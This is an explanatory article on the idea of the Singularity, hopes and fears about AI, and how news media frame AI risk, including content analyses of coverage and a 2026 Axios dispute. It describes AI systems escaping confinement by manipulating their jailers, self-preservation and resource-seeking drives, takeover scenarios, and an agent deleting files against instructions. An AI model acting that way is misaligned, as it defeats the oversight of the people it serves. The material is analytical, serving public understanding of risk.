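# Public fear of AI and the Singularity, and how the media report it

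## The Singularity and the hopes and fears attached to it

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer events. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, well before anyone had a machine that might bring it about. Journalists and bloggers took it up in the 2000s, mostly as a curiosity. By September 2026, US evening news programmes were leading with the danger that humans might lose control of artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence. Both the coverage and the public's fear draw on older ideas, and several of the terms have more than one meaning.

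### Origins and senses of the word

The mechanism behind the Singularity comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Those activities include designing machines, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The argument depends on the unstated premise that each improvement leaves the next one about as easy to find. If each improvement took far more effort than the last, machines would still get better, but there would be no explosion.

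Good's 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. By 1998, he suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival", because international competition would keep anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines. He wrote this in an autobiographical fragment, which the New Statesman (2023) printed in part.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, brought the term "Singularity" into general use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up", links between people and computers so close that the users count as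 superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

The word was in use before Vinge adopted it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential because it would bring a point "where our models must be discarded". Vinge had first noticed the problem among science-fiction writers, who found that careful extrapolation now led to an unknowable future within decades.

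The essay also predicted that critics of thinking machines would "have good press" for a while yet, and that the Singularity would loom larger over human affairs until the idea became commonplace.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil presents a hopeful view of the Singularity and predicts that it will happen in 2045. In questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes an "intimate merger" between humanity and its technology as a precursor. In this account, the Singularity itself comes when nonbiological intelligence redesigns itself so quickly that "unenhanced" human intelligence cannot follow. In 2006, the Los Angeles Times covered the prediction under the headline *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. The Singularity Summits, a series of conferences that began the same year, gave reporters an event to attend. In a 2024 interview on the radio programme Science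 Friday, Kurzweil still gave 2045 as the date.

The word "singularity" therefore covers three different claims: that machines will improve themselves in a runaway process, that nobody can predict what follows, and that people will merge with machines. A person can hold any of them without the others. Von Neumann described an unpredictable future but did not mention intelligent machines. Good described runaway self-improvement but not a merger. Brain implants that improved slowly over two centuries would merge people with machines without a runaway process. In a review of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a volume of essays by Amnon Eden and colleagues, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski called the singularity a buzzword and complained that some people mean an explosion of superhuman AI while others mean human beings who turn into "posthuman cyborgs". Eden later proposed three defining characteristics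 (superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity), which do not include merging.

The claims also conflict. If nobody can see past the Singularity, nobody can confidently forecast either paradise in 2045 or extinction. Vinge partly accepted this and reasoned only by analogy, mostly from how humans treat animals. A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. One might expect people to lose control without knowing what the machines would do with it, just as one can expect to lose a chess game to a much stronger player without being able to predict the moves.

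### Superintelligence, existential risk and other harms

Superintelligence is the current word for what Good called an ultraintelligent machine, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. It is a kind of machine, while the Singularity is an event. If engineers built a superintelligence gradually over decades, it could arrive without a Singularity. Superintelligence also differs from artificial general intelligence, the stated goal of several companies, which usually means a system that does about as well as people across a wide range of tasks. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs much faster, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind that differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of thought.

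Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. Headlines can easily omit the loss of control. Vinge suggested that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility, since humans could survive in the position that animals are in now.

People worry about AI for different reasons. In a loss of control, a system acts against what its makers and users want, and they cannot stop it. Vinge thought that confining such a system would fail. He compared it to a mind locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly, and argued that it would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. In misuse, the system does what someone with harmful aims wants, as when a fraudster clones a voice or a government automates the surveillance of its critics. Present harms are damage that AI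 already does or enables, such as lost jobs, fraud, bias, surveillance and pollution.

These categories overlap, because loss of control and misuse describe who is responsible while "present" describes when the damage happens. Voice fraud is both misuse and a present harm. A terrorist using AI to design a pandemic would be misuse on an existential scale, and an AI agent that ignores an instruction and deletes some files is a trivial loss of control. Writers often mix the categories. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) quotes a passage by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The passage begins with bias, misinformation and an arms race in autonomous weapons, warns of worse to come, and gets to human extinction a few sentences later. A reader left "worried about AI" might be worried about any of these.

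### Four pairs of hopes and fears

These fears predate AI research. British newspapers in the 1940s covered Alan Turing's computers with most of the themes reporters use now. They wrote that thinking machines would make "many people now essential redundant", that humans might die out as victims of their own inventions, and that a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer was "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb" (Oxford University Press blog, 2018).

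For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, including books by Kurzweil and the highest-grossing robot films. They found four hopes, each paired with a fear, and other scholars have since adopted this scheme.

| Hope | Fear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *Transcendence* (2014) |
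| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *WALL-E* (2008) |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | *Her* (2013) |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on their owners | *The Terminator* (1984) |

In each film, a technology that offers hope becomes a threat. The dying scientist in *Transcendence* survives because his wife uploads his mind to a computer. The system they then build makes a series of major technological advances and spreads until someone has to destroy it to save humanity. Skynet, the enemy in *The Terminator*, starts out as a defence network meant to protect the country.

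In *WALL-E*, passengers on a spaceship have almost stopped moving because machines serve them so completely. Quillette's *Robots, Rats and Hoverchairs* (2023) compares the film with Elon Musk's promise to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that "AI will do everything" and people will work only for personal satisfaction. Musk meant this as good news, but the film starts from nearly the same premise and shows a life few viewers would want.

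The film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, divided its audience. In *Could you ever love a robot*, John Bleasdale describes it as a witty romantic comedy that people leave wiping away a tear. He also cites the technology writer Jaron Lanier, who left the cinema "hollowed out" and thought the film bleaker than *The Terminator*, because at least a few humans fight back in the action films.

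In Cave and Dihal's scheme, the prospect of losing control turns the hope into fear. A machine needs intelligence and some independence to serve people well, but those same qualities would let it stop serving them. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018), an earlier essay on the history of robots, attributes this conflict to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". The conflict already appears in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", in which robots destroy their makers. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the Royal Society's write-up of four workshops in 2017 and 2018, also reports that an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles found control, or the loss of it, to be a recurring motif in films about AI.

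The scheme is limited because it covers only the English-speaking West, relies on well-known works, and depends on a judgment about which half of each pair is the hope. The public does not always agree with that judgment. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), presented the eight ideas to 1,078 people in the UK as separate scenarios, without labelling any of them good or bad. Two of the supposed hopes drew more concern than excitement. Smarter weapons for one's own country worried 34% and excited 17%, and an AI as the "perfect friend" worried 30% and excited 11%. A journalist who reports a new companion app as a promise may therefore alarm many in the audience, even if the report contains no warning.

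### The comparison with religious apocalypse

Scholars of religion have noticed that some versions of the Singularity closely resemble older stories about the end of the world. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises the case Geraci had made over the previous decade. Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts divide the universe in two, express alienation from the present half, and promise a glorious new world in which believers live in transformed bodies. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec similarly divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They deplore how slowly biological brains learn and how soon they die, and they look forward to a universe of computation that people will enter by uploading their minds. The word "apocalypse" originally meant a revelation, and it means catastrophe only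 in popular use. Headlines have borrowed the vocabulary too. In April 2018, *The Washington Post* reported Musk's warning of an "immortal dictator" from which humanity would never escape.

The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil's merger closely but hardly fits Good's argument, which is about machines designing better machines and offers no salvation. A prediction can resemble a sacred story and still be correct, so the comparison doesn't settle whether any of the forecasts are true. But the resemblance does affect how people receive the idea. In *AI vs IQ*, a book review, Cave admits to having once been sceptical about the Singularity largely because of the "quasi-religious awe" around it, which is a reaction more to the believers than to their reasons.

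### The outlets and how a story travels

These ideas reach the public through outlets that work in different ways. Wire agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell their reports to other newsrooms, so the same paragraphs can appear in hundreds of places, and anyone counting articles has to decide whether to count each report once or every time it appears. Broadcasters reach many people at once but give most items only a minute or two. Newspapers and magazines have room for interviews, reviews and opinion. The trade press, including technology sites such as Gizmodo, writes for readers who already follow the subject. Newsletters go directly from one writer or a small team to subscribers, many of them specialists. On forums such as LessWrong, Hacker News and Reddit, researchers and enthusiasts often argue about a claim days before a newspaper mentions it.

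News about AI often spreads from a research paper, company announcement or forum post to newsletters and the trade press, then to a national newspaper or wire agency, and then to television, whose clips end up back on the forums. Vinge's essay spread more slowly, from a symposium that NASA co-sponsored to the magazine *Whole Earth Review* and then to free copies online. A news story can also open with a reference to fiction. When Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned in *The Independent* in May 2014 that people were not taking AI seriously enough, the headline began with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas.

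Predictions can lose their conditions when people quote them. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vinge included that condition when he quoted the sentence. Thirty years later, the New Statesman cut the quotation off just before the condition, although it also reported Good's later pessimism.

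As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, the kind of work Good's argument depends on. No publicly available system yet far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

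## What a news frame is

Reporters choose which facts to include and which to put first, so two accurate reports on the same event can leave readers with different ideas of what the problem is, who caused it and what should happen next. Researchers call the selection and emphasis that convey these ideas a frame.

### Entman's four functions

The standard definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993) that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable and memorable in a text. Framing can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. One of Entman's examples was US news coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War. It presented civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be atheistic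 aggressors, and recommended US support for the other side.

One sentence can perform all four functions, though many perform none. "Reckless companies are building machines they cannot control, and Congress must stop them" has a problem (uncontrolled machines), a cause (the companies), a judgement ("reckless") and a remedy (a law). "Timid regulators are keeping AI-designed drugs from dying patients" has the first three and leaves readers to supply the remedy. Both sentences could be true at once, but a newspaper that printed only one would be choosing which problem its readers hear about.

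### Topic, tone and error

A frame differs from a report's topic, which is what the report is about, and from its tone, which is how favourable or unfavourable it is. One columnist might attack an AI company for building something dangerous, and another might attack it for exaggerating what its product can do. A tally of positive and negative articles would count both columns as negative, but readers persuaded by the first would want the company stopped, while those persuaded by the second would want it ignored.

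Factual errors are distinct from frames. Myers's (2009) Forbes report on that year's Singularity Summit, *Machine Intelligence*, placed the event at the "92nd Street YMCA" in New York. The 92nd Street Y is a Jewish community centre unconnected to the YMCA. Correcting this mistake would not change the article's picture of the Singularity. In other cases the whole frame depends on a false statement, so correcting it matters a great deal.

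### Rewording a fact and choosing other facts

Psychologists often use "framing" more narrowly than Entman did, to mean describing the same facts in different words. Political scientists call this equivalence framing. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option. A different group read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the certain option, and only 22% chose it. The facts were identical, so the wording must have caused the difference.

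Emphasis framing, by contrast, presents people with different facts or considerations. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997) showed participants one of two television news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Those who saw the report that emphasized free speech were more willing to tolerate the rally than those who saw the one that emphasized public disorder.

News about AI mostly frames its subject through emphasis. A "10% chance of catastrophe" and a "90% chance of no catastrophe" are equivalent, but an article on AI-designed medicines and an article on AI-designed viruses contain different information. Readers who come away from the second article more worried may be responding sensibly to what they have learned. An effect of emphasis therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone has manipulated the audience, whereas the disease experiment shows people reacting to a change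 in wording that should make no difference.

### Reports of the Singularity Summits

The Singularity Summits make a good test because several people wrote about the same small events. They were held from 2006 to 2012 by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that wanted any smarter-than-human AI to be friendly to people. About 600 people attended the second summit, in San Francisco in September 2007.

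In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) covered the talks for Reason, a libertarian magazine. The opening paragraph raises the headline's question and adds a worse possibility, that an AI might turn the whole Earth, people included, into "computronium" (matter rearranged to compute). The article doesn't mention pets again, and most of it summarizes the talks fairly. Peter Norvig of Google doubted that progress in general was accelerating. He pointed out that the world economy had grown at a fairly constant 1.6% a year over the past century, and that gains in life expectancy hadn't sped up either. The entrepreneur Peter Voss promised cheaper goods and an end to poverty. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving machines would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, which could make them dangerous competitors.

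Bailey's own position shows in the choice of remedy. One speaker suggested treating advanced AI like nuclear weapons and letting only governments own it. Bailey rejected this, arguing that governments are themselves "superhuman psychopaths", and concluded that everyone should support the Institute's efforts to build friendly AI first. Someone who read only the headline would think the danger amusing and miss this appeal to support the conference's organisers.

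*Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007), by another attendee at the same Summit, describes the keynote by the roboticist Rodney Brooks at greater length than any other talk. Bailey left Brooks out. Brooks suggested thinking of the Singularity as a period rather than an event, and thought an AI emerging by accident was about as plausible as someone accidentally building a 747 in the back yard. He also raised the possibility of an AI that regards people much as people regard chipmunks. Corwin could have made that the headline but only joked about it in brackets. The article's main point is that an intelligence explosion is worth a few people's attention even while the world has hunger and global warming to deal with. Corwin attended only the Saturday session, which may explain part of the contrast with Bailey.

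Two years later, money had become part of the story. Myers mentions the $498 ticket, the investor Peter Thiel's donations of more than $100,000 to the Institute, and two hedge fund managers who flew in from London because the Singularity mattered to their long-term investments. The article describes concrete hopes: robotic cars that would prevent drunk driving, brain implants, and cures for stroke and addiction. Myers covers the danger in one line from the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, who said that humans after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish". But Myers also calls the speakers "soothsayers" and writes of "cargo-cult enthusiasm". The only named sceptic, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had not attended and said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity.

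The New Atlantis (2009), a journal on technology and society, live-blogged the same 2009 event and called the first day's talks "rather dry and technical". The blogger thought many speakers had reused old material and added a few words about the Singularity. He admired the philosopher David Chalmers's talk and found another speaker's theory of creativity engaging but "mostly bunk". Religion came up only in the comments, where a reader compared believers in the Singularity to Christians awaiting the Rapture. The blogger agreed, but noted that these believers meant to bring it about themselves.

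| Report | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy | What the story is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey, 2007 | A superhuman AI may not care about people | Machines that improve themselves without human values | Technology has done more good than harm; governments are not to be trusted | Support work on friendly AI | Danger |
| Corwin, 2007 | Nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion is plausible | Software can do a lot with few physical resources | Dismissing the question is short-sighted | Let a few people study it | Danger, as an open question |
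| Myers, 2009 | Disease, road deaths, weak memories | Human bodies and human drivers | The futurists are strange but mean well | Their inventions | Hope, and the believers |
| The New Atlantis, 2009 | None concerning AI | None | The believers want a Rapture of their own making (comments only) | None | The conference, then the believers |

A news story could also be entirely about the believers. Weird Things, a sceptical blog, introduced an article on the Singularity's "mysterious allure" by remarking that it is hard to stay away from the meetings of people who promise eternal life as a hyper-intelligent machine. Under this frame, the question is why anyone attends. Vassar thought the blog's coverage was unfair and wrote a rebuttal. NPR, the US public broadcaster, returned to the machines in a 2011 radio report, asking in its headline whether the Singularity would be humanity's "last invention".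 The phrase is Good's, again quoted without his condition that the machine be docile.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

It became harder to tell a frame from a mistake once there was a serious book on the subject that reporters could misreport. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal Futures, summarizes Bostrom's claims. He claimed that human-level AI had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, but might come much sooner or much later. The results could be extremely good or as bad as extinction, but catastrophe was the likely default, because high intelligence can serve almost any goal, and almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

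In a review of a book he considered a must-read, Brundage remarked in passing that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas "abound in the media". He gave two opinion pieces as examples, one from Business Insider and one from Gigaom with a headline calling Elon Musk "right and wrong about AI". His remark is good evidence that some outlets got Bostrom wrong, but he didn't count articles, so it can't show how common the problem was.

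The complaint is that when Musk, Bill Gates and others praised Bostrom's book, columnists tried to refute them by listing what AI could not yet do. Bostrom accepted that capable machines might be decades away, but argued that making them safe was hard enough to justify starting at once.

Whether such a column contains a mistake depends on what its author concludes from the list. If the author writes that Bostrom is wrong to expect dangerous machines soon, that is an error, since his book makes no such prediction. If the author concludes that safety research can wait, he or she has misreported nothing but disagrees with Bostrom about the remedy, and should answer his argument about lead time. In a middle case, the author lists real limits and leaves readers to infer that the worry is silly. Every sentence in that column may be true, but its emphasis can still give readers a false belief about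 what Bostrom thinks.

Two other headlines in Brundage's reference list show the difference between a frame and a mistake. MIT Technology Review called Bostrom an "AI Doomsayer" in April 2015. That is a frame because it picks out the catastrophe, which he did consider the default, and leaves out the extremely good outcomes. Popular Science had announced in a January headline that Gates feared AI but that "A.I. Researchers Know Better". Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers in the article, suspected that growing complexity might block superintelligence, but he also said that "we just don't know enough" to make more than informed guesses. Judging by that quotation, the headline was mistaken, at least about Bengio.

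### The Axios dispute of November 2026

By late 2026 the arguments of the Summits had reached the heads of the largest AI companies, and a single phrase could start a public quarrel. On 25 November, the US news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which described "a common view inside Anthropic", the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to Mills's unnamed sources, the view was that humanity should "surrender some decision-making power" to superintelligent systems. The headline at the top of the page was *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*.

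Giving up free will is very different from giving up some decision-making power. A passenger in a driverless taxi no longer decides when to brake, but has as much free will as before. In the text, Mills attributed the idea that one leads to the other to critics who saw a "slippery slope", but the headline didn't mention the critics. None of the people Mills quoted used the words "free will". Alexandr Wang of Meta objected to a "handover", and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of "agency".

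The text also mixed a forecast with a recommendation by describing some Anthropic employees as believing that humanity "will", and in many cases "should", hand over authority. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, separated the two when he told Mills that the view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety and that they "don't always think it's good".

Mills tied this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by citing Amodei's earlier statements. The quotations are mostly sound, but some look different in context. In February 2026 Amodei told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that in "life critical, safety critical cases, we really want to turn it over". The transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026) shows that this was an exception to a rule he had just stated, that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even where they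 made somewhat worse decisions. Mills included that rule further down, but left out Amodei's statement earlier in the interview that he did not want AI to replace judges or the Supreme Court.

The remark about weapons lost more of its context. According to Mills, Amodei thought that democracies might one day need weapons that fire without human involvement if their enemies used them first. He said this in the interview transcribed in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, hours after the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The interviewer had asked why Anthropic would not supply its AI without restrictions, and Amodei gave autonomous weapons as one of two examples of uses that worried him. He conceded that they might be needed at some point, but said that today's systems were nowhere near reliable enough.

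Other evidence in the article supports Axios better. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people, and he added that the system could derive from human values. But deciding who gets what is much closer to governing than to driving a car.

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in Newsweek, quoted him as saying that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest" he did. He accused the report of blurring the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task. He said his views on AI completing tasks were mixed. He called handing government over to AI "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human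 free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Altman had used the same words about handing society's future to AI at a conference earlier that month, so the "clash" seems smaller than the headline implied.

The denial addressed the headline much more than the claim in the text that some people inside Anthropic favour handing over some decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Axios told Newsweek that the report "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length, but the report gives the company's spokesperson one sentence. Neither side addressed the central question of whether "free will" was a fair summary of the reporting below it. The phrase overstated that reporting, which supports a narrower but still newsworthy story, that some employees of a leading AI company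 think people should eventually let machines make some important decisions.

Reports of the denial then framed Amodei in new ways. Newsweek used "warns" in its headline, which presents him as raising the alarm, while the Straits Times used "denies", which presents him as the accused. A shorter title on the Straits Times page had him denying "surrendering free will to AI", which reads as if the free will were his own. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported the distinction between governing and tasks alongside the news that Anthropic's newly listed shares had fallen below their opening-day price. The Lebanese news site Ya Libnan published a version of that follow-up as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

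The journalist Lovely (2026) rejected the terms of the argument in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, writing that all the companies were racing to replace people with machines and that "no one voted for this". Lovely objected to companies building superintelligence at all, whereas the problem in the Axios article was what people might hand over to it once it existed. For Lovely, Amodei's promise of democratic control therefore came too late. Mills also quoted Musk, who still expected people to become "like pet Labradors" nineteen years after Bailey's headline.

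### Do analysts find the frames they look for?

A fair objection to the four functions is that they are so loose that anyone can apply them to any text and will tend to find what they expected. Someone who thought the absent doctoral student's doubts were the main point of the Forbes article would enter "inflated claims" as the problem and "enthusiasts" as the cause. If the subject of the New Atlantis row were the conference instead of AI, the problem would be weak talks and the cause lazy speakers. Entman's definition applies to a particular "item described", so an analyst who doesn't choose the item in advance can produce two frames from one text.

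Researchers limit this freedom by writing the rules before they read the articles, allowing "none" as an answer, and having two people apply the rules separately. They then measure how far the agreement exceeds chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 articles into "danger" and "not danger", agree on 80, and each put 70 under "danger". Two people who sorted at random in those proportions would agree on 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is mediocre despite the 80% agreement.

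Jörg Matthes and Matthias Kohring (2008) went further and no longer had coders name the frames. Their coders recorded only individual elements, such as who was blamed and whether the article offered a remedy. A statistical procedure then grouped articles whose elements often occurred together, and the researchers treated each group as a frame. This method makes it harder to read a broad pattern into one memorable article. It still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the elements, and agreement between coders may reflect a shared prejudice.

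Omissions need a different check, because a coder can't mark what isn't in the text. Nobody could tell from Bailey's article alone that it left out the keynote speaker. Finding an omission takes a second account of the same event or the full transcript behind a quotation, and studies that code large numbers of news articles seldom have either.

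## What studies of AI news coverage have counted

Most claims by critics of AI coverage are about how often reporters use a frame. Some complain that the news is mainly alarm, others that it is mainly promotion for the companies. A close reading of a few articles can show how a frame works, but not how common it is. To measure that, researchers use content analysis, which means counting features of a defined set of texts by written rules that other people can apply.

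Neither complaint fits the counts well. Before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most studies found more coverage of benefits than of harms. Harms have received more attention since then, but articles about them mostly concern jobs, deception, privacy and bias. In the largest sample, about 3% of AI articles mentioned an existential risk. All these figures depend on choices that researchers made before reading the articles.

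### How a content analysis works

Researchers first choose which outlets and dates to study, and the choice of outlets can change the result. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. They kept 208 articles that had AI as a main subject and mentioned it in the title or first paragraph. Benefits dominated in 46% of them and costs in 37%. But almost half the articles came from the Journal, a business paper, where benefits dominated in 58%. Without the Journal, the result reverses, with costs dominating in 46% of the remaining 108 articles and benefits in 34%.

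Researchers then write a search string, the words an article must contain for a database to return it. Searching for "AI" can return many unrelated articles. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news organisations and got 48,201 articles, of which only 8,924 were about artificial intelligence. Some of the others were about Air India. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, had to require capital letters because "ai" is a French verb form, and they removed headlines in which "bard" meant Shakespeare, not Google's chatbot. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, left out the abbreviation because it matched authors' initials. This removed the false matches but also excluded every article that never spells the term out.

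The codebook lists what coders should record and how they should decide. It must specify, for example, whether one sentence about extinction is enough to make an article "existential" or whether extinction must be the main subject. Vicsek and colleagues' codebook had 40 variables. Coders using it counted a benefit if the article described it as certain or possible, but not if the article described it as unlikely.

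Two or more people then code the same articles separately, and the researchers calculate how far their agreement exceeds chance. For *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), two coders looked for seven frames in 100 articles and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. After they discussed their disagreements and recoded the disputed articles, it rose to 0.84. Because the second figure reflects that discussion, a new coder using the same codebook would probably reach a level of agreement closer to the first.

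Many recent studies use a language model to label articles because a team can't feasibly read 40,000 of them. The researchers compare the model's labels with those of human coders on a small sample. Precision (P) is the share of the model's labels that the humans agree with, and recall (R) is the share of the humans' labels that the model also assigns. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R) and runs from 0 to 1.

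A model with mediocre precision and recall is less reliable for labelling single articles than for estimating totals. Suppose it labels 100 articles "existential" with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.70. Only 65 of the labels are right, but the model also missed 30% of the existential articles, so the true total is 65/0.70, or about 93. The errors nearly cancel, but they may not when the model is used on a year or country that the test sample didn't cover.

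Other errors are systematic. Zai and colleagues analysed the same coverage by hand and by computer, and found that the automated method overestimated politicians' role and underestimated journalists' role. The program recognised names, and an article can name a minister without giving the minister any say in it.

### Search strings and denominators

An example with invented figures shows how much these choices matter. A newspaper publishes 50,000 articles in a year, and 2,000 of them contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" somewhere. Of those 2,000, 60 (3%) mention extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A stricter search, for AI in the headline or first paragraph, returns 500 articles, of which 40 (8%) mention either outcome. The percentage also depends on whether the researcher divides by all the articles found or only by those that report some harm.

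| Search (invented figures) | Divided by | "Existential" articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI anywhere in the text | all 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| AI anywhere in the text | the 400 that report a harm | 60 | 15% |
| AI in headline or first paragraph | all 500 | 40 | 8% |
| AI in headline or first paragraph | the 160 that report a harm | 40 | 25% |

The shares for this one newspaper range from 3% to 25%. A critic could truthfully quote the high figure to argue that the press is obsessed with doom, or the low one to argue that it is complacent. As a share of everything the paper printed, the figure is 0.12%.

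Real studies also leave a choice of which total to use when calculating a percentage. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) examined how often journalists write as if AI had a mind. Their sample was 18,032 English-language articles about AI, published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 1,631 focused on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The model was presented as an agent that does things in 742 articles, and as something that thinks or understands in 144. Those 144 articles make up 0.8% of all the AI coverage, 8.8% of the coverage of language models, and 19% of the articles that treat a model as an agent.

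Human-like language is therefore rare or fairly common, depending on the denominator. Some articles used it when repeating company claims, but others used it to attack the product, for instance by calling chatbots "bullshitters". Nguyen and Wischnewski report that how often human-like language appeared depended on the outlet and hardly at all on the region, with The New York Times and The Straits Times among the heavier users. Only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as their subject used a negation to deny that it could act.

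### Coverage before ChatGPT

*Media Representations of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, reviews 30 studies of earlier coverage. Business angles predominated, as Sanguinetti and Palomo report in their summary of the field, and researchers had concentrated on Western outlets, especially American and British ones. CAIS, a German institute for internet research, describes AI in its *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage* as a niche topic until the mid-2010s and later coverage as generally optimistic.

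Zai and colleagues found much the same in a quality paper and a tabloid from each of the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland in the two years up to mid-November 2022. Most articles were about progress or economic consequences, and most of the positions in them favoured AI. Ethics came up much less.

Part of the explanation is whom reporters quote. In 52 of the 208 articles Vicsek and colleagues studied, everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product, and benefits dominated in 71% of those. Benefits dominated in only 12% of the articles that quoted nobody with a stake. University researchers counted as having a stake if the product was their own. The quotations may not have caused the tone, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the maker. In New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, drawbacks still dominated 38% of the time, because the journalists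 added their own criticism. The figure for The Wall Street Journal was 7%.

The problems these articles raised were mostly unlike those in later debates. More than half (53%) mentioned that AI didn't work well enough. About a quarter raised bias or inequality, and a similar share raised power and regulation. Mass job losses came up in five of the 208 articles, and a threat to humanity in only a few. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it were usually complaining about unrealistic visions.

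*A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) cites two earlier studies of the longer trend that had opposite results. One found that US coverage became more negative between 2009 and 2018, and the other found that British and American coverage became more positive between 1980 and 2020. Both could be right, since coverage could have become more negative for part of that longer period and still more positive overall.

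### Coverage after ChatGPT

Sanguinetti and Palomo collected 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The number of headlines rose from 273 to 1,409. Positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%, but positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

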